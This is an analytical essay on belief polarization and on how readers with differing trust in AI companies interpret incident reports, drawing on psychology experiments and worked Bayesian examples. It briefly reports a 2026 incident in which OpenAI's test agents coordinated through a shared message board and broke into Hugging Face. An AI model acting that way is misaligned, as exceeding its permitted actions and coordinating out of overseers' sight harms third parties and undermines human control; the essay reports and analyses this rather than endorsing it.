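The classic evidence for polarization comes from an experiment on capital punishment that Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong and consistent views, half in favor of the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared neighboring states with and without the penalty, and the other compared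 murder rates before and after states adopted it. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so a student's preference for one method could not explain the overall results.

For each study, students first read a card with only the finding and said how much it had changed their views. They then read the details, critics' objections and the researchers' replies. Afterward, they rated the study's quality, wrote a short essay explaining the rating, and again said how much their views had changed.

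Both sides rated the study that agreed with them as better done. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters of the death penalty gave the study that found deterrence 1.5 and the other study −1.6. Opponents gave the same studies −2.1 and −0.3. This is biased assimilation, the tendency to judge evidence as stronger when it agrees with what one already believes.

The students' accounts of how their own views had changed were odder. These are the average changes in support for the death penalty that they reported after reading the details and criticisms:

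| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| After the study finding deterrence | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| After the study finding no deterrence | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| Both together | 1.5 | −1.7 |

Supporters and opponents of the death penalty both said that a study contradicting their view of whether it works had strengthened their position. Lord and his coauthors concluded that mixed evidence "will frequently fuel rather than calm the fires of debate."

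### Feeling changed and being changed

The students were reporting how much they thought they had changed. A researcher can instead ask for people's opinions before and after reading the study and measure the difference. The two methods often disagree. One reason is that someone who has just written a short essay criticizing a study feels more confident, and if asked right away whether it changed his mind, he may well answer whether he liked it instead.

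Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment with 118 Americans recruited online, using the original wording. As in the original, each side rated the study that supported its view as better. Supporters of the death penalty reported moving 2.6 points further toward it, while opponents reported moving 3.1 points further away. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) had also found polarization in the changes people reported, generally stronger among those with extreme views. But other researchers had rerun the study and measured change by subtracting people's initial opinions from their final ones, and according to Guess and Coppock, none of those replications had found the two sides moving apart.

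Subtraction also has a weakness, because strong opponents of the death penalty start near the bottom of the scale and have almost no room to show that they have become more opposed. In Guess and Coppock's experiment, opponents who read one study on each side averaged 1.8 afterward on a scale that starts at 1. They had more room on the factual question of whether the death penalty reduces crime, where they averaged about 2.5 out of 7 and supporters averaged about 5.1.

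The original study also had no comparison group. All 48 students read the same mixture of studies, so nobody could say what they would have thought after reading something else. Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to read two studies in favor of deterrence, two against, two inconclusive ones, or another combination. The main comparison included 287 supporters and 395 opponents.

People moved toward whatever they had read. Reading two studies in favor of deterrence rather than two against it made a difference of about one point out of seven in people's belief that the death penalty deters crime, for supporters and opponents alike. It made a smaller difference to whether they favored the death penalty, about 0.7 points for supporters and only 0.2 for opponents. The evidence affected opponents' view of the policy less, which is understandable if they object to executions for reasons unrelated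 to deterrence.

This version of the experiment also tests the effect of mixed evidence, which was the original concern. People who read one study on each side believed slightly more in deterrence than people who read two inconclusive studies. The difference was about 0.3 points among both supporters and opponents, though only the opponents' figure was distinguishable from chance. If mixed evidence drove the two sides apart, it should have made supporters believe more in deterrence and opponents less.

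The same people therefore showed both biased assimilation and persuasion. A person can call a study poorly done and still think its conclusion a little more likely than before. Much of the published reaction to the Hugging Face report consisted of judgments about OpenAI's motives, vocabulary and competence, which are a poor guide to whether the writers' own estimates of the danger had changed.

### How common is backfire?

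In one of two other experiments, Guess and Coppock showed 1,169 people pairs of videos about the minimum wage. People who saw two videos in favor of raising it named a higher figure than people who saw two against. The difference was about $3.10 among those who had already wanted a high minimum wage and $1.30 among those who had wanted a low one. Others saw one video on each side, and a comparison group saw videos on dull points of state wage law. The mixed pair raised the preferred wage by roughly 50 or 60 cents relative to the comparison group, among opponents, moderates and supporters alike. The videos mentioned particular wage figures, which may have helped move everyone's answers in the same direction.

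Their gun control experiment is closer to the circumstances of an AI incident because it took place in June 2016, days after the mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, then the largest in modern American history. A nationally representative sample of 2,122 people saw graphs suggesting that strict gun laws go with less gun violence, graphs suggesting that they go with more, or no graphs. The graphs had almost no effect on anybody's score on a combined measure of gun policy views. On the single question of whether gun laws should be stricter, the graphs linking strict laws to more violence cut support by 7 or 8 percentage points among people who had favored such laws, and by a statistically negligible 2 or 3 points among those who had not. Guess and Coppock suspect that views were hard to shift during a national argument, which may also be true in the weeks after a widely covered AI incident.

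Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates had the sign expected if people move toward the evidence. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that some people may still have moved the other way, since an average can hide a few such cases. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), looked for such people after giving participants mixed evidence about capital punishment, and concluded that real polarization occurs but infrequently. They also noticed that some apparent cases were people who had started with no particular view and then formed one.

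Research on correcting false beliefs has similarly found little evidence of backfire, in which a correction strengthens the belief it was meant to correct. A well-known 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that corrections about weapons in Iraq could have this effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tried 36 versions of that design on different issues and, Guess and Coppock report, found evidence of backfire in only one. In a later book, Wood and Porter tested more than fifty corrections and found no backfire.

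There are exceptions, some of them on subjects that people like to compare with AI. Nyhan and colleagues found that correcting a myth about vaccines made people who were already averse to vaccination say they were less likely to get vaccinated, and Nyhan and Reifler found the same a year later. Another researcher found that some ways of presenting climate change to Republicans backfired. Tone may partly explain these results. *Confronting Core Issues* tested arguments that GPT-3, an early language model, wrote against the political positions participants said they cared about most. It found credible evidence of polarization only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

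In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) generalizes from this work and many other experiments to argue that a newspaper article, video or summary of a scientific finding usually moves people about five percentage points toward the position it supports, whichever side they start on. About a third to a half of the effect remains after ten days. In the one case where he measured it again after thirty days, it had not fallen further.

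Some of Coppock's results are only roughly parallel. In one experiment, people read an article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favor of a flat income tax. Among participants recruited online, Republicans moved 1.13 points toward the flat tax on a seven-point scale, and Democrats moved 0.54. Republicans had liked the idea more to begin with, so the gap between the parties grew by more than half a point even though both were persuaded. The minimum wage videos had the same lopsided effect. Coppock calls such differences mild and rarely important in politics, but they seem more important if the question is whether evidence brings people together. The experiments strongly support the claim that groups move in the same direction, but give weaker support to the claim that they move by the same amount.

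### When people know little to start with

Kahan's group used nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, to study people before they had taken sides. According to Pew Charitable Trusts (2009), about 80 percent of the people in the experiment had heard little or nothing about it. Even so, 90 percent had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Kahan's group thinks these opinions came from a quick emotional response.

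*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008) reports an experiment in which some of the roughly 1,850 participants received balanced information about the technology's risks and benefits, and others received none. The information divided people by cultural worldview. Those with egalitarian or communitarian values tended to conclude that the risks outweighed the benefits, and those with hierarchical and individualistic values tended to conclude the opposite. Many commentators had expected people to view nanotechnology more favorably as they learned about it. Polls seemed to support them, since people who said they knew most about nanotechnology were also the most likely to think it safe.

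Kahan said in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) that the pollsters had been "confusing cause with effect," because people who are enthusiastic about technology tend to learn about new technologies before others do. The same caution applies to any survey that finds people who know more about AI are either more or less afraid of it.

This is better evidence for polarization than the death penalty study because Kahan's group compared people who had received the information with people who had not, rather than relying on people's impressions of whether they had changed. The result has to be reconciled with Coppock's findings.

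The nanotechnology results may differ from Coppock's because people had no settled opinion on nanotechnology. Voters already know what they think of the minimum wage, and a video adds only a little to the many arguments they have already heard. Someone reading about nanotechnology for the first time has to decide what sort of thing it is, and may do so by asking whether it looks more like industrial pollution or technical progress. In Kuhn and Lao's terms, many of these people were probably forming an opinion for the first time rather than hardening an old one. The gap between groups still appears, but it might have opened anyway once people had thought about the subject. A less promising explanation is that balanced information lets each side take what it likes, whereas most of Coppock's materials argued for one conclusion. The minimum wage experiment included a mixture of videos from both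 sides, and it still moved everyone in the same direction.

AI in 2026 falls somewhere between the two cases. Most people have heard a lot about it and many use it, so their general feelings are probably more settled than feelings about nanotechnology were in 2008. But few had a view about what happens when hundreds of AI agents in a security test discover a shared message board. The nanotechnology result is therefore more relevant to the first report of an unfamiliar kind of incident than to the tenth.

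### Does skill with numbers make it worse?

Kahan's climate survey did not show whether numerate people were using their skill to defend their side. Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues tested this in an experiment with about 1,100 American adults, reported in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017).

They showed participants a small table of invented results and asked what it indicated. In one version the table concerned a skin cream:

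| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The cream looks effective at first because 223 is the biggest number. But 75 percent of the people who used it improved, compared with 84 percent of those who didn't use it. To get the right answer, a person has to distrust the first impression and compare proportions. Other participants saw the same numbers with the columns swapped, so in that version the cream worked.

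For the other participants, the researchers relabeled the table to compare cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns in public with cities that had not, and the columns showed whether crime had risen or fallen. In the skin cream version, people who were better with numbers were more likely to get the right answer, whatever their politics. In the gun control version, they did much better when the right answer suited their political side than when it didn't, and this difference was larger for them than for people who were worse with numbers.

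This fits identity-protective cognition, but a simpler tendency to check surprising results more carefully could also explain it. Someone who already believes that gun bans reduce crime has no particular reason to check the arithmetic in a table that appears to support that belief. If the table appears to contradict it, he looks again, and if he is numerate, he will find the trick. People also do this on subjects unrelated to their group, such as when a restaurant bill is unexpectedly large.

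The part of the result that attracted the most attention, that political bias in reading the table grew with numerical skill, has also held up poorly. Persson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy*, using a design and analysis they had committed to in advance, and did not find reliable evidence of this pattern. So it would be unwise to assume that the most technically able readers of an AI report are the most biased.

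Even if the original result were reliable, it would only show how people read a table. Participants said what the numbers showed but not whether their opinion of gun control had changed, and the death penalty experiments give ample reason not to infer a change of opinion from how people read the data.

### What happened after real nuclear accidents

People in experiments read what the researcher gives them and finish in half an hour, while a real accident stays in the news for weeks and commentators explain what it means.

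In spring 2011, about a month after the Fukushima nuclear accident, Jones, Elgueta and Eiser (2015), in *Reconciling nuclear risk*, asked 140 staff and students at the University of Sheffield to meet all of Britain's electricity demand from a mix of coal, gas, nuclear, renewables and imports, with no source supplying more than half. They chose about as much nuclear power as a similar group had a year before the accident, and national polls also found only a moderate, short-lived dip in British support. But the two Sheffield groups were different people, so some individuals may have become more supportive and others less, with the changes canceling out.

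Supporters had kept their position mainly by stressing that Britain needed nuclear power. Jones and colleagues count this as one of four strategies that Eiser and others described after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. A supporter could say that such accidents are rare, that this one had little relevance to Britain, that the benefits of nuclear power are large, or that the industry would become safer as a result. All four are easy to adapt to AI. For example, someone can say that the Hugging Face attack came from a test with the safeguards off, so it has little relevance to the products people use.

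These strategies did not necessarily make anyone more favorable to nuclear power. In a British community near a nuclear plant, researchers found that opinion became slightly more negative after Chernobyl. People who favored nuclear power took in the bad news but gave it less weight, and they were less likely to see the accident as a catastrophe.

After the Fukushima accident, support for nuclear power collapsed in Japan, opposition rose and stayed higher in Germany and Switzerland, and opinion in Britain, France and Sweden shifted moderately or briefly. Distance can't explain the difference between Germany and Britain, since they are about equally far from Japan. The British government quickly reaffirmed its commitment to nuclear power, while Germany's reversed course. It is hard to tell from these facts whether governments led public opinion or followed it, but the gap between Germans and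 Britons could widen without the British becoming more supportive of nuclear power.

### What to expect from a single report

The same report will probably move most readers on both sides slightly in the same direction. In the invented example, concern might rise from 60 to 65 percent in one group and from 40 to 45 percent in the other. If Coppock's estimates of how quickly such effects fade apply here, concern would fall back to about 62 and 42 percent within ten days. The gap would stay near 20 points, or grow slightly if the more concerned group found the report more persuasive. The groups could move in opposite directions, particularly when the subject is new to people or the account is written as an attack on them, but this should be uncommon.

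That estimate is based on experiments with articles, videos and summaries that mostly argued for something. A company's incident report is harder to classify. OpenAI's July post described an alarming event but also gave a good deal of reassurance about how the company was handling it, so a reader could reasonably finish it less worried than a headline had made him. Parallel updating means only that groups will tend to move in the same direction. They could all become calmer after reading a company's report, while a report by outside investigators might make the same people more worried.

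Coppock also excludes messages about which groups hold which positions. When Americans learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, Republicans usually become more favorable to it and Democrats less favorable. Elite cues like this, in which political leaders or commentators signal what their side thinks, can therefore move the two groups in opposite directions, which evidence seldom does. If a senator denounces an AI report as a pretext for regulation, readers receive the evidence and the cue together, and an experiment on the evidence alone will not predict their reaction.

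Outside experiments, people also read different things. Coppock thinks the existing differences between groups come mainly from such cues and from unequal exposure to arguments on each side. Suppose half of the more concerned group reads a report of AI misbehavior, but only a tenth of the less concerned group does. If the report raises concern by five points among its readers, the first group's average rises by 2.5 points and the second's by half a point. The gap grows by two points, although every reader responded in the same way.

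## Can two reasonable readers draw opposite conclusions from a company's report?

A company that reports on its own product chooses whether to publish, when, and in what words. Its readers therefore have to judge both the company and the danger it describes. Two people can read the same report and reason without bias, yet one can end up more worried and the other less.

### How much one report should change a belief

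The standard account of how evidence should change a belief rests on Bayes' theorem. Suppose AI agents are hard to control in 50 of 100 possible situations, and companies publish an alarming report in 20 of those 50 and in 5 of the other 50. Agents are then hard to control in 20 of the 25 situations with a report. Someone who knows only that a report has come out should therefore raise their confidence that agents are hard to control from 50 to 80 percent.

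The belief rises because a report is four times as probable when agents are hard to control (40 percent) as when they are not (10 percent). This ratio is called the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. To apply it, a reader converts their belief to odds and multiplies the odds by the ratio. A belief of 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1, which become 4 to 1, or 80 percent. A reader who starts at 20 percent has odds of 1 to 4, which become 1 to 1, or 50 percent. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

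These two readers start and finish 30 points apart, but both become more worried. People who agree on the likelihood ratio always move in the same direction, wherever they start. Many psychologists concluded that anyone who moves the other way has made a mistake. In 1982 Lee Ross and Craig Anderson called belief polarization contrary to "any normative strategy imaginable," meaning any proper method of reasoning.

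### When readers disagree about something else

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that this conclusion is too strong. In one of their examples, Smith and Jones leave an unfinished chess game in a faculty lounge. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning, but they disagree about a second fact, which player has the white pieces. Alice thinks Smith does and Bob thinks Jones does, so Alice decides that Smith is the stronger player and Bob decides that Jones is.

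A second unknown can lead two readers to opposite conclusions only if it affects the evidence in some way other than through the main question. Suppose the readers disagree about how a company trained its agents. If training affects what the company reports only by making the agents easier or harder to control, the report must still shift both readers' views in the same direction. Disagreement about the company's honesty can shift them in opposite directions, because honesty affects what the company publishes whatever its agents are like.

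Take two readers who each think there is a 50 percent chance that AI agents are hard to control. They also agree on how likely two kinds of company would be to publish an alarming report:

| | If agents are hard to control | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Candid company | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Self-promoting company | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A candid company reports problems mainly when they exist, while a self-promoting company hides real problems because they might frighten customers or regulators, and exaggerates small ones because they make the product sound powerful.

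The readers disagree only about which kind of company this is. One is 90 percent sure that it is candid. For her, the probability of a report is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.38, if agents are hard to control, and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.13, if they are not. The likelihood ratio is about 2.9, so her belief that agents are hard to control rises to about 75 percent. The other reader is only 10 percent sure that the company is candid. For him, the same calculation gives probabilities of 0.22 and 0.37, a ratio of about 0.6, and his belief falls to about 37 percent.

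Now suppose a separate finding appears that both readers trust, with a likelihood ratio of 4. Perhaps a university team has seen similar behavior in its own tests. Both multiply their odds by four:

| | Trusts the company | Distrusts the company |
|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| After the company's report | 74.5% | 37.3% |
| After the separate finding | 92.1% | 70.4% |

The gap between the two readers shrinks from 37 points to 22, and the distrustful reader is much more worried than he was at the start, without first having to change his mind about the company. If anything, the new finding should make him think slightly better of the company, since its report now looks more accurate than he had supposed.

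However, shared evidence does not always bring people closer together. If the readers had started at 10 and 2 percent, the separate finding would have moved them to about 31 and 8 percent, widening the gap from 8 points to 23.

### What the example assumes

The example assumes that the readers agree on all four probabilities in the first table, that there are only two kinds of company, and that a company's candor is unrelated to whether agents are hard to control. It also assumes that the probability of the separate finding depends on how agents behave and not on the company's motives. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack meets this last condition only in part, because OpenAI set the investigation's terms.

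The 0.2 in the table matters most because it makes the self-promoting company less likely to publish when the trouble is real. Suppose instead that such a company publishes alarming reports with probability 0.4 whether or not the trouble is real. Its reports would not be evidence either way. The distrustful reader would still move from 50 to about 52 percent, because he allows a small chance that the company is candid. So a reader who thinks a company exaggerates all the time has a good reason to ignore its report. He would be reassured by it only if he held the stronger belief that the company would have kept quiet about anything serious.

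That stronger belief is hard to apply to the Hugging Face attack, because the break-in was already public and OpenAI would have taken a risk by keeping quiet about it.

If an alarming report reassures a reader, silence should worry him. With the numbers above, if the company published nothing, the distrustful reader would go from 50 to about 55 percent, while the trusting reader would fall to about 42. Someone who takes each alarming report as hype and each quiet month as proof that nothing is wrong is not following Bayes's rule, whatever probabilities he assigns.

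The philosopher Kevin Dorst has turned this consequence into a general objection. On the standard Bayesian account, a person's belief today must equal the average of the beliefs he expects to hold later, so he can't rationally predict which way his opinion will move. But in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst points out that people's opinions often do move predictably. Someone who starts spending all his time with AI skeptics can guess that he will become more skeptical. *Rational Polarization* argues that differences in trust or background belief don't remove the problem, and it favors changing the standard assumptions over calling such people irrational. So the worked example can explain why two people react differently to one report, but not why a person's views move steadily and predictably toward those of his friends.

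### How often reasonable people would split

Jern and colleagues tested whether their examples were unusual by having a computer assign the probabilities at random, 20,000 times for each of several setups in which two reasoners' beliefs could move in opposite directions. The simulated reasoners moved further apart in 5 to 12 percent of trials. The researchers took this as a sign that the effect isn't rare. But that is still a small minority of trials, even in setups that allowed the effect, and random numbers are a poor guide to the beliefs people actually hold.

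They then tested 417 people online with a made-up medical case. Participants saw a chart showing how often patients had each of four diseases, grouped into two classes. They judged which class a new patient's disease belonged to, then saw two contradictory test results. For some participants, one result pointed to a common disease in the class they already favored and the other to a rare disease in the other class. Someone reasoning well would dismiss the second result as a probable error and become more confident in the class they favored. When the researchers reminded participants that the tests could not both be right, 43 percent became more confident, compared with 22 percent of a control group. Without the reminder, the most common response was to become less confident. The researchers claimed only "qualified support" for their theory, which seems right because people adjusted in roughly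 the sensible direction more often than chance would explain, but many did not.

Jern and colleagues also showed how the students in the 1979 death penalty study could have been reasoning soundly. Suppose Alice is 80 percent sure that executions deter murder, but thinks that most experts disagree and that researchers who hold a mistaken view sometimes let it bias their results. She can then reasonably suspect that the study contradicting her is biased. With the probabilities Jern and colleagues chose, reading one study on each side raises her confidence from 80 to about 88 percent. It lowers Bob's from 20 to 12 percent, because he doubts deterrence as strongly as she believes in it and also thinks most experts disagree with him. The example shows that reasonable people can move apart after reading the same evidence, but the students only reported that their views had done so, and their views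 may not have actually changed that way.

Their treatment of Plous's nuclear near misses is more useful for thinking about AI. A supporter of nuclear power may expect every plant to have breakdowns and think that a safe one contains them, while an opponent may think that a safe plant doesn't have breakdowns. A contained breakdown then fits the supporter's idea of a safe plant and the opponent's idea of a dangerous one. Neither needs to suspect the plant's owners of anything. People who disagree about whether a well-run AI laboratory would ever lose track of its agents can draw opposite conclusions in the same way, and a more trustworthy source would not make them agree.

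### Is danger good marketing?

The argument about companies' motives intensified in the fall of 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he feared AI would wipe out humanity, and people still at the company gave their own estimates of the risk. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that such warnings also advertise the technology's extraordinary power. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), added that they present the work to investors as deserving enormous sums and draw attention away from damage AI is already doing. AP's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarms, but with motives unclear* (2026) pointed to the money at stake and to the companies' political goals ahead of the American midterm elections.

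In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) called this sort of thing "criti-hype," which he described as "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism." He complained that journalists repeat estimates of a 10 or 20 percent chance of extinction without asking for evidence, and that technology executives have made dramatic predictions for years without being right.

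Jones's complaint about the record is reasonable in Bayesian terms. If executives issue the same warning every year whatever is happening, the warning has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and a reader can fairly ignore it. But ignoring it leaves the reader as worried as before and gives him no reason to think AI is safe. Jones also wrote that none of the dangers, including loss of control, had happened. That claim was hard to defend in October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, although the attack was far less serious than extinction.

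Scott Alexander had already defended OpenAI against the charge of staging a stunt. He made a broader case in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half of those surveyed gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. He also pointed out that the leaders now warning about AI had given the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and argued that the plot would be a very stupid business plan.

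The survey is his best point for anyone who distrusts the companies, because it offers a reason for concern that does not depend on them. But it measures opinion about the future, so it can't show whether a particular company has described a particular incident fairly. The history of the leaders' views is good evidence that they are sincere. But people who sincerely think a technology is dangerous, and especially their marketing staff, may still notice that saying so attracts investors.

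Whether a company would be stupid to alarm the public on purpose depends on what it says. Predicting that AI might one day end humanity does a company little harm and can make its product sound impressive. But if it admits that its agents broke into another company, and names that company, the victim has grounds to sue, legislators have an example, and customers learn that the AI company lost control of its own test. A cynic can reply that large companies may welcome regulation if they can afford to comply and their smaller rivals can't. That reply works for regulation that would bind the whole industry, but not for lawsuits, which fall on the company that made the admission.

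The marketing theory is therefore more convincing for general warnings than for incident reports, and least convincing for the embarrassing parts of those reports. OpenAI admitted that one of its teams had noticed the agents' message board in May. This doesn't make the product sound powerful, so OpenAI is more likely to have admitted it out of candor than as marketing. The evidence isn't conclusive, because outside investigators were about to publish their own account and OpenAI may have wanted to speak first.

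*The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) describes how people make such judgments more generally. They ask whether a source is expert and shares their goals, and they trust it less if they suspect a hidden motive. A source that says something unexpected, such as criticizing its own side, can gain credibility with people who normally distrust it. But people sometimes feel they are overhearing a message meant for somebody else. If they think the speaker is knowledgeable but has interests opposed to theirs, they may sensibly conclude the reverse of what he says. Someone who believes OpenAI wrote its July post for investors is in that position.

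### Distrust without dismissal

If distrust of AI companies usually led to dismissal, Americans would be a complacent people. Quinnipiac University, which runs regular national polls, asked adults about AI soon after the September warnings. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives these results:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Trust in the leaders of AI companies | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, none at all 45% |
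| Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
| Effect of AI on their day-to-day lives | More harm than good 53%, more good than harm 34%, no opinion 13% |
| Which concerns them more | People using AI to harm humanity 52%, autonomous agents harming humanity 33%, volunteered "no harm" 2%, no opinion 12% |
| Importance of US guardrails for AI | Very 74%, somewhat 17%, not so 3%, not at all 4% |
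| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| What US companies should do about the pace of development | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47%, another option or no answer 23% |

Among American adults, 74 percent have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73 percent are concerned about a threat to human survival. Even if everyone else were concerned, about 47 percent of adults would have to be both distrustful and concerned, which is nearly two thirds of the distrustful. Most people who distrust the leaders therefore do not dismiss the threat.

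The worked example seemed to suggest otherwise because its distrusted company exaggerated small problems, but people can also distrust a company because they think it downplays big ones. Such a secretive company might publish an alarming report with probability 0.2 if agents are hard to control and 0.05 if they are not. That is half as often as the candid company in either case, but the likelihood ratio is still 4. A reader certain that the company was secretive would go from 50 to 80 percent, just as he would if he trusted it completely.

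Quinnipiac did not ask which of these faults people had in mind when it asked about trust. In its earlier poll, in March, 76 percent said that companies were not transparent enough about how they use AI, and 74 percent said that the government was not doing enough to regulate it, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. These answers suggest that people suspect concealment more than exaggeration. Writers who call the warnings a sales pitch may be unusual in seeing distrust mainly as a reason to be less afraid.

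In the poll, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life had hardly changed since March, despite the Hugging Face attack and the September warnings in between, but the poll can't show what any report did to people's opinions. Most people were more worried about humans misusing AI than about agents acting on their own, so a report of AI misbehavior usually concerns the less common fear.

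### Is trust itself biased?

The worked example assumes that one reader has 90 percent confidence in the company and the other has 10 percent. Both are reasonable if they based those figures on the company's record. If each instead trusts whoever supports the conclusion their group prefers, the arithmetic is still correct, but the starting figures are biased.

Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman tested for this in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011). They showed Americans a photograph of an invented scientist and his credentials, which included a doctorate from a leading university and membership in the National Academy of Sciences. Participants then read a passage from his supposed book and said whether he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. In some versions of the passage he called climate change a serious danger, and in others he said the evidence was too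 uncertain. Other invented scientists wrote about nuclear waste and about laws on carrying concealed handguns.

People's answers depended heavily on the climate scientist's conclusion. When he said the danger was real, egalitarian communitarians were much more likely than hierarchical individualists to accept him as an expert. When he expressed doubt, the pattern reversed. Kahan and his coauthors proposed that people keep a biased count of the experts. Someone who leaves out each scientist he disagrees with will sincerely believe that most real experts agree with him, so telling him to listen to the experts won't help. A reader deciding which computer scientists to believe about AI could do the same.

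Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that experiments of this kind do not establish the motive. In these experiments, which they call "outcome switching," researchers keep everything about a study or scientist the same and switch only the conclusion. To attribute the result to motive, researchers need the switch to change nothing relevant except whether the participant likes the conclusion, but it also changes whether the conclusion fits what the participant already believes. They make the same objection to experiments that keep the information constant and switch the party endorsing it. Kahan's way of measuring group loyalty makes it hard to separate liking a conclusion from already believing it. As he explains in a post by the Cultural Cognition Project, he uses political or cultural outlooks as a stand-in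 for the groups people belong to, and people with different outlooks usually start with different beliefs about the climate as well.

A doctor with excellent credentials who says that smoking is harmless will lose most people's confidence, and group loyalty isn't needed to explain why. Suppose a woman is 90 percent sure that climate change is dangerous and, based on a scientist's credentials, 80 percent sure that he is a real expert. She thinks real experts are right about such things 90 percent of the time and impostors half the time. If he says that climate change is dangerous, her confidence that he is an expert rises to about 87 percent. If he says that it isn't, her confidence falls to about 59 percent. A man who is 90 percent sure that climate change is not dangerous would react in the opposite way. Their reactions would match the pattern in the 2011 study even though neither of them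 is trying to protect anything.

By the same calculation, a purely reasonable woman who hears the scientist deny the danger should think less of him, but she should also become less sure that he is wrong. Her belief that climate change is dangerous should fall from 90 to about 66 percent. If she marks him down and keeps her belief unchanged, she has given him less weight than her own estimate of his expertise requires. In the 2011 experiment, people rated the scientist's expertise, and those ratings can't show whether they also adjusted their own beliefs. In the later death penalty experiments, people did adjust this way, rating unwelcome studies as worse but still moving toward their conclusions.

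None of this rules out motive. A person's starting beliefs may have formed over years of wanting to agree with his friends, so a critic who treats them as free of motive may only be overlooking a bias that came earlier. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still lists the role of prior beliefs among the field's open questions.

The two explanations call for different ways of communicating a risk. Druckman and McGrath explain that a person who wants the truth but distrusts the source needs evidence from a source he finds credible. A person who is protecting a conclusion or his place in a group will find fault with that evidence too, so the communicator would have to change that person's goal or make the evidence less threatening to him.

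Researchers can get around the problem by changing people's goals and leaving the evidence alone. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment by Toby Bolsen and colleagues on an American energy law passed in 2007. Participants generally supported the law when told that their own party endorsed it, and opposed it when told that the other party did. But participants who had been warned that they would have to justify their position ignored the endorsements and responded to the facts about the law. Both groups should have had the same beliefs about which party is more credible, so this is better evidence than the 2011 study that goals matter. It still concerns a single law, and people rarely read the news expecting to have to defend their opinion of it.

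## Who is alarmed by AI misbehavior and who dismisses it?

Most studies of who worries about AI ask about the technology in general, such as whether AI will do harm, whether companies should slow down, or whether respondents would trust a self-driving car. They don't ask respondents to react to a report of a specific incident, such as agents breaking into another company.

These surveys of general concern still help predict who is likely to be alarmed after reading such a report. If two readers agree on how strong the evidence is, their views shift in the same direction, and the one who was more worried beforehand ends up more worried. The surveys don't predict whose views will shift most or who will dismiss the report as hype, because that depends on how people judge the evidence and its source.

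How much someone worries about AI in general also only partly predicts how much they worry about a particular problem. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. Its 403 American participants rated their concern about 16 possible problems, including job losses, fake videos, handing over control to AI systems, and superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially everything. People who worried about one problem tended to worry about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48 between any two. At that strength, people's worry about jobs would account for only about a quarter of the variation in their worry about losing control.

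### Worldviews and distrust of technology

Kahan's theory seems to predict that individualists will resist warnings about AI and egalitarians will believe them, as with nuclear power, because large private companies build AI and warnings about it invite regulation. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) reports a May 2021 survey of 3,524 American adults that examined both groups using questions adapted from Kahan's scales.

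Individualists did see more benefit in AI and support its use more, but so did egalitarians, who are usually more suspicious of disputed technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may expect automated systems to weaken the hierarchies they dislike. The survey predates ChatGPT and introduced AI as something that blocks spam, diagnoses skin cancer and predicts what people will buy. Egalitarians who now associate AI with a few very rich companies might answer differently.

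The researchers also measured general aversion to risk and distrust of technology, the latter with statements such as "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable." People who distrusted technology supported AI less, but risk-averse people, surprisingly, supported it slightly more. The table shows the share of variation that the statistical model explained with and without the four values. Both versions of the model included age, sex, race, education, income, job type and politics.

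| What people were asked | With the four values | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI will benefit them | 27.4% | 13.4% |
| Whether AI will benefit society | 26.2% | 11.0% |
| Support for using AI | 47.0% | 46.1% |
| Support for careful management of AI | 23.5% | 9.0% |
| Support for government regulation of AI | 20.1% | 8.4% |

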